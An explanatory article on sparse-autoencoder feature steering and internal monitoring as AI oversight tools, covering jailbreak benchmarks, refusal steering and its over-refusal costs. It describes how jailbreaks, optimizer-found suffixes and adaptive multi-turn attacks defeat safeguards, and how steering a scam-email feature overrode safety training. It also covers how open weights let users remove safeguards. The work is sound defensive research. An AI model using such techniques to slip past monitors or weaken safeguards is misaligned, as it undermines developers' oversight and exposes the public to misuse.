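# Feature steering and internal monitoring as tools for AI oversight, and how well they withstand adversarial users

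## Features, steering, probes and the adversarial user

Feature steering and internal monitoring oversee a large language model through the numbers it computes, rather than through its input and output text. Monitoring reads those numbers to identify what the model is processing, such as a conversation that has turned to weapons. Steering changes them while the model runs in order to change its output. Older oversight methods include training models to refuse some requests, writing standing instructions and filtering text. Internal methods are appealing because a disguised request may look harmless as text but still be detectable from the model's internal numbers. It is harder to say how much of that advantage remains when people try to defeat the safeguard.

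### What a model computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. Inside each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of artificial neurons processes the information already in the list. Both add their results to the list rather than overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the stream as a shared channel that the components read from and write to. After the last layer, the model turns the total into probabilities for the next token, picks a token and repeats the process.

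An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. A list of *d* numbers is also an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions. In a large model, *d* is in the thousands, so the arrow can point in a great many directions.

A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things (it is polysemantic), so trying to read activations by finding one neuron for bridges and another for French mostly fails. The usual explanation starts from two hypotheses, on which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) based their work in *Scaling Monosemanticity* at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The first is that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, called a feature. The second, superposition, is that a network fits in more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. A space has room for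 only as many directions at exact right angles as it has dimensions, but with thousands of dimensions it has room for vastly more that come close. Because most concepts are absent from most text, the slight overlaps between these directions seldom matter.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, points out that overlapping features interfere with one another, which makes the effect of changing one hard to predict. The theory of superposition is also less settled than its wide use suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own, so such neurons are not proof of superposition. Templeton and colleagues call superposition a useful working theory that researchers have not tested much.

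### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. It rewrites each activation as a few active features out of many thousands or millions, then rebuilds the activation from those few. Write **x** for the activation. The encoder computes a strength for each feature *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i^{\mathrm{enc}} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i^{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

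The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The number *b* is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, which is how a feature comes to be off. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, each in proportion to its strength:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and **x̂** is the rebuilt activation. Training minimizes both the squared distance between **x** and **x̂** and a penalty on the total strength of the active features. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild **x** by activating every feature slightly, and nobody could interpret the result. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two other ways to limit the active features, one that keeps only the *K* strongest and another, JumpReLU, that zeroes any feature below a learned threshold.

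An SAE is trained without a list of concepts to find. Researchers, or a second language model, read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a label for it. The label is only a guess about what the feature represents.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, using the residual stream halfway through the layers. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35 per cent uncaptured. In the largest SAE, about 65 per cent of the features never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. Still, the SAEs found features that individual neurons did not closely match. For 82 per cent of the features the team checked in the smallest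 SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The team also had another Claude model write explanations for randomly chosen features and neurons and use them to predict their activity. By this test, the features were clearly easier to interpret than the neurons.

### Reading and writing

A toy case with three dimensions shows both operations. Suppose the activation is (2, 1, 0) and the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one. To read the feature, take the dot product:

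2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2

Writing to the activation means adding some multiple of the direction to it. Three times the direction is (1.8, 2.4, 0), so the new activation is (3.8, 3.4, 0). Reading it again gives 3.8 × 0.6 + 3.4 × 0.8 = 5, which is three higher than before, and every later layer computes from the altered numbers. The model's weights, the values it learned in training, don't change.

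The same toy example shows why steering has side effects. The reading of a second feature, with direction (1, 0, 0), rises from 2 to 3.8, although the change wasn't meant to affect it. A third feature, with direction (0, 0, 1), still reads zero because its direction is at right angles to the change.

A real SAE reads through its learned encoder, which has separate weights, an offset and a cut-off at zero, rather than by taking the dot product with the direction it writes. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates. A feature can therefore be good for detection but poor for steering, or the reverse, so a developer has to check each separately.

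Templeton and colleagues steered by clamping, which means holding a feature at a fixed value whatever the input. They split the activation into the part the SAE can rebuild and a remainder, changed one feature in the rebuilt part, put the remainder back untouched and let the model carry on. For a target value *c* this comes to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

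Steering a feature to a target activation of 5 raises it by 3 on a token where it is 2, raises it by 1 where it is 4, and lowers it by 2 where it is 7. Simple addition would change the activation by the same amount on every token.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations without changing them. Developers train it on activations from examples they have labelled, such as harmful and harmless requests. *EasySteer* (2025), a paper on software for steering models, describes the common linear form, which takes the dot product of the activation and a learned list of weights, then converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. Because a probe learns from labelled examples, it detects only what developers chose to look for, and each new target needs its own labelled data. An SAE takes far more compute to train, but it yields millions of candidate features at once, including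 ones nobody would have thought to look for.

Templeton and colleagues compared features with probes on a few concepts, building each probe direction from the same few examples they had used to find the feature. They could not interpret the probe directions, and in most cases steering with them did not work as intended, even where steering with the feature had. They added that these results are weak evidence about probes built from more data, which monitoring systems generally have.

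### The Claude 3 Sonnet demonstration

Researchers had been steering language models, mostly small ones, for some time before 2024. SAEs had a shorter history, and Anthropic's earlier work with them used a one-layer model. Eight months later, on 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published the Claude 3 Sonnet study, which showed that the approach also worked on a model that paying customers were using.

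Its best-known feature fired on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the team clamped the feature to ten times the highest value they had seen in ordinary text, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping features to around a hundred times their usual maximum tended to make the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

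Anthropic then put the altered model online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Willison (2024), an outside user's note on the demo also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, reports that the model's first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate". Anthropic had changed only the model's activations, and stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor retrained it.

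The study also has more useful examples than the bridge. One feature was active on many kinds of programming error. Turning it up made the model produce an error message for correct code, and turning it down made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without its bug. This is decent evidence that the feature was part of how the model handled bugs, not just correlated with them.

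The study also found that turning up a scam-email feature made the model write a scam email, which its safety training normally prevented. Steering can therefore weaken a model's safeguards as well as strengthen them, so it matters a great deal who has access to it.

Templeton and colleagues wrote that their features looked plausibly useful for safety, but that their work did not establish that any of them were. Most of the demonstrations are single prompts with single responses, chosen because they were striking. Anthropic treated them as a starting point, and its *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) later tested steering more systematically as a way to reduce social bias.

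### Three uses in oversight

One experiment from the same study shows, on a small scale, most of what developers hope to do with these tools. The researchers asked the model to forget a word. It replied as if it had, although a model of this type cannot forget a word that is still in the conversation. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers turned that feature up, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. Turning up a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer.

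Detecting misuse requires reading the model's internal activations but not steering them. A developer runs a probe or monitors chosen features on a service's conversations, then sends suspicious ones to a human reviewer or a check that uses more compute. Monitoring doesn't change the model's answers, so a mistake either wastes reviewers' time or misses misuse. The practical difficulties come from the volume of conversations and the need to monitor them live.

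Changing a model's behaviour during a conversation requires steering, which means editing its internal activations. The developer might amplify a feature associated with refusal, either all the time or only when an internal signal passes a threshold (a rule called a gate). If the steering is mistaken, the user gets a worse answer or a refusal that makes no sense.

In an audit, an investigator uses the same tools to test a model, usually with no live user involved. The investigator steers the model to see what it would do under other internal conditions, as Anthropic's team did with the forgotten word. Templeton and colleagues hoped that interpretability might become a "test set for safety", a check on whether a model that looked safe in training will stay safe in use. The investigator could draw the wrong conclusion, however, because behaviour that appears under steering may never occur without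 it.

### Who the adversarial user is

An adversarial user deliberately tries to obtain output that the safeguards are meant to prevent. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this goal "misuse enablement" in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, and distinguishes it from the goals of breaking a system or stealing its data. How hard such a user is to stop depends heavily on which parts of the system they can access.

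Most people can only send prompts and read the responses. They can't see the activations or any monitor. Their main tool is the jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) models a more restricted user, who submits one prompt and sees one response. Real users can also read a refusal and reword the request in response, which is an adaptive attack. The benchmark doesn't cover attacks over several turns, so a good score is little evidence that a model can withstand a persistent attacker.

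Some services let customers do more than send text. A fine-tuning service lets them train the model further on their own examples, and a service could also let them steer it. *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed* (2026), a position paper, argues for a related control that would let customers supply lists of numbers as input alongside ordinary text. It claims that this creates no fundamentally new way to attack a model, because customers would still see only outputs. That argument addresses what an attacker could observe more than what an attacker could get the model to do. The scam-email result is a reason to treat the second question separately, at least where the control acts directly on the model's features.

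When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, inspect every activation and alter whatever they like, including the safeguards. Some of the tools they need are already public, and defenders use the same ones. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools that Google released for its open Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

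NIST groups public fine-tuning services and downloadable weights under "model control" because both let an attacker modify the model. But they differ greatly for oversight, because a company that hosts a customer's fine-tuned model still runs the computation and can monitor it, while someone who downloads the weights can run the model without a monitor.

### Counting failures

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce the output the safeguards were meant to prevent. The rate depends on whether attempts or requests are counted. If a person tries ten wordings of one request and only the last works, the rate is 10 per cent by attempt and 100 per cent by request. The rate also needs a baseline, since a model may answer some harmful requests with no trickery at all. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* therefore runs every request twice, plain and disguised, and compares the results.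 Success can also be a matter of degree. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) had two automated graders score how far each response gave the attacker what they asked for, and reported one minus the average as a safety score.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so Assogba and colleagues say a defence should be specific as well as effective, meaning that it should preserve the model's ordinary usefulness. A defence can reduce that usefulness by causing over-refusal, which evaluators usually report as the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses.

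The matching figure for a monitor is its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Even a low rate can produce mostly false alarms when harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a hypothetical service has a million harmless conversations a day and a hundred harmful ones. A monitor that catches 90 of the harmful conversations and has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would also flag 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would be harmful.

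## How a feature is chosen and steered

Templeton and colleagues could pick the Golden Gate Bridge feature because it made a striking demonstration. A developer building a safeguard starts with a behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, and has to find features that produce it. Developers usually collect activations, pick candidate features, test their effect, choose a layer and a strength, and then apply the change while the model runs. Researchers disagree most about how to pick the features, and their different methods explain part of the dispute over whether SAE steering works well.

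### From sample text to a steered answer

To collect activations, the developer runs the model on sample text and passes each activation through the SAE, which gives a strength for every feature on every token. The developer then chooses which tokens to use. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) uses only the tokens that the model generates, on the grounds that activations on the prompt reflect how the model processes its input, while activations on the answer are closer to the behaviour that steering is supposed to change. It then reduces each feature's strengths across an answer to one number, usually the highest.

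The public SAEs that Assogba and colleagues used have roughly 65,000 or 131,000 features. Grading full answers for every feature would take too long, so developers usually narrow the list with a statistic that is quick to compute. They then steer with the remaining features and compare the answers with unsteered ones, ideally on prompts not used for the selection.

Many developers steer near the middle of the model. For three of their four models, Assogba and colleagues started from the middle layer, tried its neighbours and kept the layer with the best balance of safety and usefulness. The fourth model had an SAE available for only one layer. Steering can fail more often in deeper layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that, in a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7 per cent of features at layer 20 failed to respond within the range of strengths tested, against 46 per cent at layer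 36.

Developers usually set the steering strength relative to the feature's natural range, because too little has no effect and too much ruins the text. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) searched for the best setting by trying 14 strengths for each feature, all multiples of its highest known activation. With every steering method they used, the model followed its instructions less well as the strength rose. Cho and colleagues avoid this search by setting the strength to the feature's average activation on answers that turned out to be correct.

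The developer also decides where in the conversation to steer. Cho and colleagues steer from the last token of the prompt onward. Jørgensen and Hansen, in *Steering LLMs?*, steer every token, including the marker that opens the text. Assogba and colleagues skip such markers because they differ too much from the text used to train the SAEs.

The last step is to add back the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged, as Templeton and colleagues do. The developer computes this error before editing the features. Without it, the model would lose information on every token, even if no feature were changed. The steering formula in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) has no such correction, so, taken literally, it mixes the effect of the feature with the damage from imperfect reconstruction.

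### Adding, clamping and setting to zero

A developer can edit a feature in three main ways. The table shows what each edit does when the feature is absent from a prompt and when it is strong.

| Operation | Feature reads 0 | Feature reads 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 | becomes 5 (up 5) | becomes 13 (up 5) |
| Clamp to 5 | becomes 5 (up 5) | becomes 5 (down 3) |
| Set to zero | stays 0 (no change) | becomes 0 (down 8) |

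Clamping can weaken a feature it was meant to strengthen. If the feature promotes refusal, clamping it to 5 lowers it on the prompts where it was strongest. A higher target avoids this. Wu and colleagues' "minimal clamping" also avoids it by raising a feature that is below the target but leaving a higher one alone, so the 8 would stay at 8.

Setting a feature to zero is clamping it at zero. This suits a developer who wants to remove a concept, since it has no effect on prompts where the feature is absent. If the developer instead subtracts a fixed amount, such as 5, an absent feature becomes −5. The SAEs described earlier never produce negative values, because their encoders turn negative results into zero, so their training is no basis for predicting how the model will respond.

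Wu and colleagues found that clamping performed worse on average than adding. But clamping performed much better on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the 2-billion-parameter one, so the ranking may not hold for larger models.

### Why a fixed shift is one fixed vector

Adding fixed amounts to several features seems to require running the SAE on every token. It doesn't, as Assogba and colleagues show. Write **h** for the activation and **z** for the list of feature strengths that the encoder computes from it. Let **Δ** list the shift for each feature, let **m** hold a one for each chosen feature and a zero for the rest, and let α be the overall strength. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The edited features are

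$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \alpha(\mathbf{m}\odot\boldsymbol{\Delta})$$

The decoder multiplies this list by the matrix of feature directions, $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds its offset:

$$W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z}' + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \alpha W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{m}\odot\boldsymbol{\Delta}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The reconstruction error, computed before the edit, is

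$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{h} - W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Adding the last two lines gives the steered activation. The term $W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z}$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does the offset, so both cancel:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{m}\odot\boldsymbol{\Delta})$$

The combined steering vector does not depend on anything the encoder computed, so it is the same for every prompt. Suppose a developer raises a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) by 3 and lowers one with direction (0, 0, 1) by 1. With α = 1, the combined vector is (1.8, 2.4, −1). Adding it changes the activation (2, 1, 0) to (3.8, 3.4, −1) and the activation (0, 0, 5) to (1.8, 2.4, 4).

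Assogba and colleagues checked this on four models by running both versions over thousands of tokens. On average, the results differed by about one part in five million or less, which is rounding error. The precomputed vector took less than 0.08 milliseconds per token, while the full SAE took between 0.9 and 2.2 milliseconds, or 13 to 29 times as long.

With a fixed shift, the SAE helps the developer design the vector, and the service never needs to run it. The vector is the same for a bread recipe as for a request about weapons, though later layers may respond to it differently, so the answers need not change by the same amount. An adversarial user has no detector to fool but can still look for wordings that overcome the shift. The drawback is that the shift also applies to every harmless request.

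The cancellation fails for clamping, because the size of the change depends on the feature's reading. Suppose a disguised request still concerns a dangerous topic, but the relevant feature reads 0 instead of 8. Setting that feature to zero would then do nothing. A gate with a threshold of 4 would also stay shut, so the model would answer without steering. Clamping to a high target is less sensitive to the error. With a target of 50, the misreading changes the push from 42 to 50, which may hardly matter. A gate can also open by mistake and steer a harmless conversation.

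If an SAE uses ReLU or JumpReLU, the service can read one feature quickly because it doesn't have to compute the others. If the SAE keeps only the *K* strongest features, whether one is active depends on all the others, so the service has to run the whole encoder.

### Ways of picking candidates

The simplest way to choose a feature is to search for its label. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts feature labels for many SAEs, and language models wrote most of these labels. Wu and colleagues warn that the labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features with the tags people gave their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They treated each feature as a classifier that predicts a tag when the feature is active on enough of a post's tokens, then kept the best-matching pairs of feature and tag.

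A developer who has examples of the target behaviour can choose features without using labels. *Look Before You Steer* scores each feature by how often it fires on prompts for the task minus how often it fires on neutral prompts, and keeps the top 300. Assogba and colleagues similarly compare the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak. Any such ranking can favour features that respond to unrelated differences between the two sets of text, such as length or formatting.

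Even a sound ranking can leave out useful features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested rankings of this kind across several tasks and steering methods and found that taking the top-scoring features was consistently suboptimal. One likely reason is feature splitting, in which an SAE spreads one concept over several narrower features. Selecting by rank may then include some of these features and leave out others that steer about as well.

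*CorrSteer* looks for features that are stronger when the model answers well. Cho and colleagues grade the model's answers and compute the correlation between each feature's strength and the grade. They set the steering strength to the feature's average strength over the right answers. For example, if a feature's strength is 0 and 1 on two wrong answers and 4 and 5 on two right ones, the correlation is about 0.97 and the steering strength is 4.5. They discard features with negative correlations because steering with those consistently made performance worse.

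The method comes in three versions. The first uses the single feature with the highest correlation in the whole model, and the second uses the best feature from each layer. The third keeps only those features from the second version that improve results when used for steering. Cho and colleagues present this last step as the causal test that separates useful features from coincidental ones. Yet on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, steering with the unfiltered features scored higher than steering with the filtered ones on five of eight benchmarks.

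That model refused 47 per cent of 108 harmful requests without steering. Steering with the single best feature did not change this rate, but steering with one feature per layer raised it to 74 per cent. The same approach, with features picked for arithmetic, lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 54 to 40 per cent, though results varied greatly between runs. Amplifying a feature that correlates strongly with correct answers therefore does not necessarily produce more correct answers.

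### Measuring what a feature does to the output

Arad and colleagues argue that developers should choose features by their effect. They first project a feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction most favours. They then steer the feature on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and see whether any of those tokens becomes a likely continuation. If the best-placed of them has probability *p* and rank *r* in a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens, they compute

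$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

with and without steering. The difference is the feature's output score. Its input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that also appear among the 20.

Two of their examples show the contrast. A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Turning it up moderately had no visible effect, and turning it up strongly made the model keep repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

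Arad and colleagues scored 6,800 randomly chosen features in two Gemma models and found that few scored high on both measures. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. This fits the order in which a model works, since early layers interpret the text so far and late layers determine the next token. A feature can therefore reliably detect the word "primary", which later layers use as information about the text, without making the model more likely to write it.

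Filtering by output score roughly doubled how often steered text contained the tokens a feature most promotes. That result is partly circular, because the filter selects features for promoting those same tokens. The score also measures only the effect on the next token, so it should work well for a topic with characteristic words and less well for behaviour that emerges over a whole answer, such as bad advice in a helpful tone. *Look Before You Steer* uses a broader test, dropping any feature that barely changes next-token probabilities, whichever tokens are involved.

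Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, asks how much a feature reveals about which of two datasets a text came from. If the feature fires at rate $p_A$ in one dataset and $p_B$ in the other, the information is

$$j = H\!\left(\frac{p_A+p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_A) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_B)$$

where *H* measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event, from zero when the outcome is certain to one bit when it is a coin toss. The quantity *j* is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A feature that fires at rates of 50 and 60 per cent gives 0.007 bits, while one that fires at 0 and 10 per cent gives 0.052, about seven times as much. A simple difference in rates would treat the two as equal.

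Morise then builds a vector that should bring the model's firing rates closer to those of the target dataset. The algorithm adds one feature at a time, choosing whichever should reduce the total divergence most and recalculating the strengths of the others. It excludes any feature that would push the text too far from a reference set of ordinary language. It predicts these effects by passing the vector back through the same SAE and does not run the model to measure them.

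The trial asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write a question about a topic and used steering alone to set the type of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. The steered model scored above 0.9 out of 1 for matching the intended type on four of the seven types. On Gemma-2 9B, steering beat a written instruction on five of the seven. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Morise reports the best match across many steering strengths, and the language model that judged the questions had also filtered the examples used to build the vectors.

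### AxBench and the dispute over it

The most influential challenge to SAE steering came from Wu and colleagues in January 2025. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2 2B and two in Gemma-2 9B. They steered the model toward each concept while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that gets a zero on any of them, for example by ignoring the instruction, scores zero overall.

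They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. They scored each method by the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method in *AxBench* | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
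| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction jointly to detect a concept and steer the model. Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. SAE features were less effective at steering than all three methods, and prompting was the most effective.

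The table also contains the best evidence that a method that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer well. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels were partly to blame for the SAE results. Arad and colleagues argued that the benchmark had also used the wrong features for steering. They repeated the test on Gemma-2 9B and dropped features with output scores below 0.1. The average rose from the original 0.191 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31. These averages are close to or better than ReFT-r1's.

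The filter accounts for only part of the improvement. When Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark without it, the scores were already higher than the original ones, at 0.293 and 0.387. They suggest that different sample instructions or an unstable judge may explain the difference. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the improvement came from the rerun and only a quarter from better selection. The filtered averages also appear to cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the averages for other methods cover all concepts. Better selection clearly helped at layer 20, but describing the gain as "nearly threefold", as they do, overstates the effect of selection.

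Jørgensen and Hansen reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They labelled SAE features using Stack Exchange tags, and on several forums steering with these features matched the LoRA score from *AxBench* but stayed below prompting. The choice of features wasn't the only change, because tags such as "baseball" are simpler than Neuronpedia's descriptions, and prompting also improved with them. But steering closed most of its gap with prompting in how well the output expressed the concept, so simpler labels can't be the whole explanation.

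Jørgensen and Hansen's results also complicate the case for output scores. Steering became only modestly worse when they removed the output-score filter, so features chosen purely for matching a tag still had the expected effect. This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues' claim that a feature's activations are a poor guide to its use for steering, but the two teams measured different things. A low input score means that a feature activates on words other than the ones it promotes, which could easily be true of a feature that detects baseball posts well.

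The number of features may matter as much as their quality. *AxBench* and both replies steered one feature at a time. Assogba and colleagues found that blocking jailbreaks often took tens to hundreds of features, and they say one reason earlier attempts looked ineffective is that they used only a handful. The refusal results in *CorrSteer* fit that explanation, since steering one feature had no effect but steering one per layer had a large effect.

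Prompting still works best for getting a topic into an answer, which is what *AxBench* measures. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train these models to follow prompts, while steering is a form of "controlled damage". But a safeguard also has to work when the user may be trying to defeat it. Someone who writes a jailbreak can argue with an instruction in the prompt or tell the model to ignore it, but neither tactic removes a vector that the developer adds to the activations. *AxBench* didn't include adversarial users, so its ranking doesn't show which method would hold up better against them.

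## Steering toward refusal, always or only when a signal fires

A developer who has found a refusal feature can keep it turned up in every conversation. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft. The model gave fewer harmful answers, but it also refused many harmless requests and did worse on exam questions and arithmetic. Later methods try to avoid these problems by steering only when a prompt looks dangerous.

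### One feature, always on

O'Brien and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the activations after the model's sixth layer. They asked the model how to make a petrol bomb and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. To find out which ones caused refusals, they clamped each in turn while the model answered 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, some framed as role-play or hypotheticals. With one feature clamped, the model refused 97 per cent of the unsafe prompts, up from 58 per cent.

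In the main tests, the team held that feature at 10 or 12. For comparison, they ran the unsteered model with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to behave responsibly and refuse users who kept pressing.

| Result (%) | No steering | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
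| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |

The safe prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, only sound dangerous. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems. In the multi-turn attacks, a second language model plays the adversarial user. It starts with harmless questions, moves toward a harmful goal over up to ten turns, and backs off to try another approach when the target model refuses. The team ran about 100 of these conversations for each of five goals.

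Going from 10 to 12 did more harm than good. The model's refusal rate rose 5 percentage points on unsafe prompts but 28 points on safe ones, and its arithmetic score fell 34 points. The team had picked the feature using prompts from the same test set, which may make the results look slightly better than they are, but the effect is too large to be mostly luck.

The system prompt barely reduced accuracy, and on average it stopped slightly more of the multi-turn attacks than the stronger clamp did. But its effect varied widely with the attacker's goal. Attacks aimed at malware and at an extremist manifesto succeeded less than 8 per cent of the time, while those aimed at petrol bombs succeeded 97 per cent of the time, more often than with no safeguard. Steering at 12 lowered the success rate for all five goals.

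Even the average is doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper O'Brien and colleagues report it as 71.2 per cent, not 29.4, for what looks like the same system prompt, with identical results on the single-prompt tests. They attribute such differences to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. Against persistent attackers, steering was far better than the instruction if the higher figure is right, but slightly worse if the lower one is. The single-prompt results are more reliable. In those tests, the instruction added less than a third as many refusals as strong steering did, so steering produced refusals that this instruction could not, but with much greater drawbacks.

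The same trade-off appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger open model from Meta. Clamping a refusal feature at 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 60 to 80 per cent and lowered arithmetic accuracy from 79 to 61 per cent. At 3.0, refusals rose by only two more points, while arithmetic accuracy fell to 7 per cent. A developer who chooses the clamping strength by measuring only refusals could easily miss this drop.

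Steering stopped some attacks with much less loss of accuracy than others. One kind of attack uses an optimizer to find a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when added to a request. O'Brien and colleagues generated such strings against Phi-3 Mini without steering, and the strings worked 54 per cent of the time. When the team clamped two refusal features at a mild 4, their success rate fell to 13 per cent and MMLU fell by only three points. Mild steering did much less against an attacking model that rewrote its request after each failure. Clamping the main feature at 4 lowered that attacker's success rate only from 91 to 87 per cent, and the rate reached 10 per cent only at 12, where accuracy collapses. The two tests used different numbers of features, but another likely reason for the gap is that the rewriting attacker could respond to the steered model, while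 the optimizer's strings were generated against the unsteered one.

### Wrong answers without refusals

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, so over-refusal cannot explain the lost accuracy. On MMLU, the model picked option C far more often than any other letter, although each letter is correct about equally often.

The SAE itself didn't cause the drop in accuracy either. When the team passed activations through it without steering, MMLU accuracy fell by only two points and arithmetic accuracy rose by three. Turning up a feature for philosophy led the model to credit the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, and clamping that feature could lower accuracy even more than steering toward refusal, so the problem wasn't limited to refusal.

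O'Brien and colleagues did not trace the cause, but the way clamping works suggests an explanation. Clamping a feature to a high value raises it most where it is weakest, so constant clamping changes the model's activations most on harmless prompts. The change also disturbs overlapping features that the model needs to answer the question.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying the feature's natural value, which should have no effect on prompts where the feature is absent. Multiplying by 100 barely affected MMLU accuracy, but multiplying by 500 reduced it to below 2 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the model must have mostly stopped giving valid answers. The feature is evidently present, very faintly, in ordinary exam questions. Multiplication also raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 22 to 74 per cent while hardly changing refusals of unsafe ones. Multiplying the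 feature is therefore not selective enough, and a developer needs a separate signal for when to steer.

### Putting steering behind a gate

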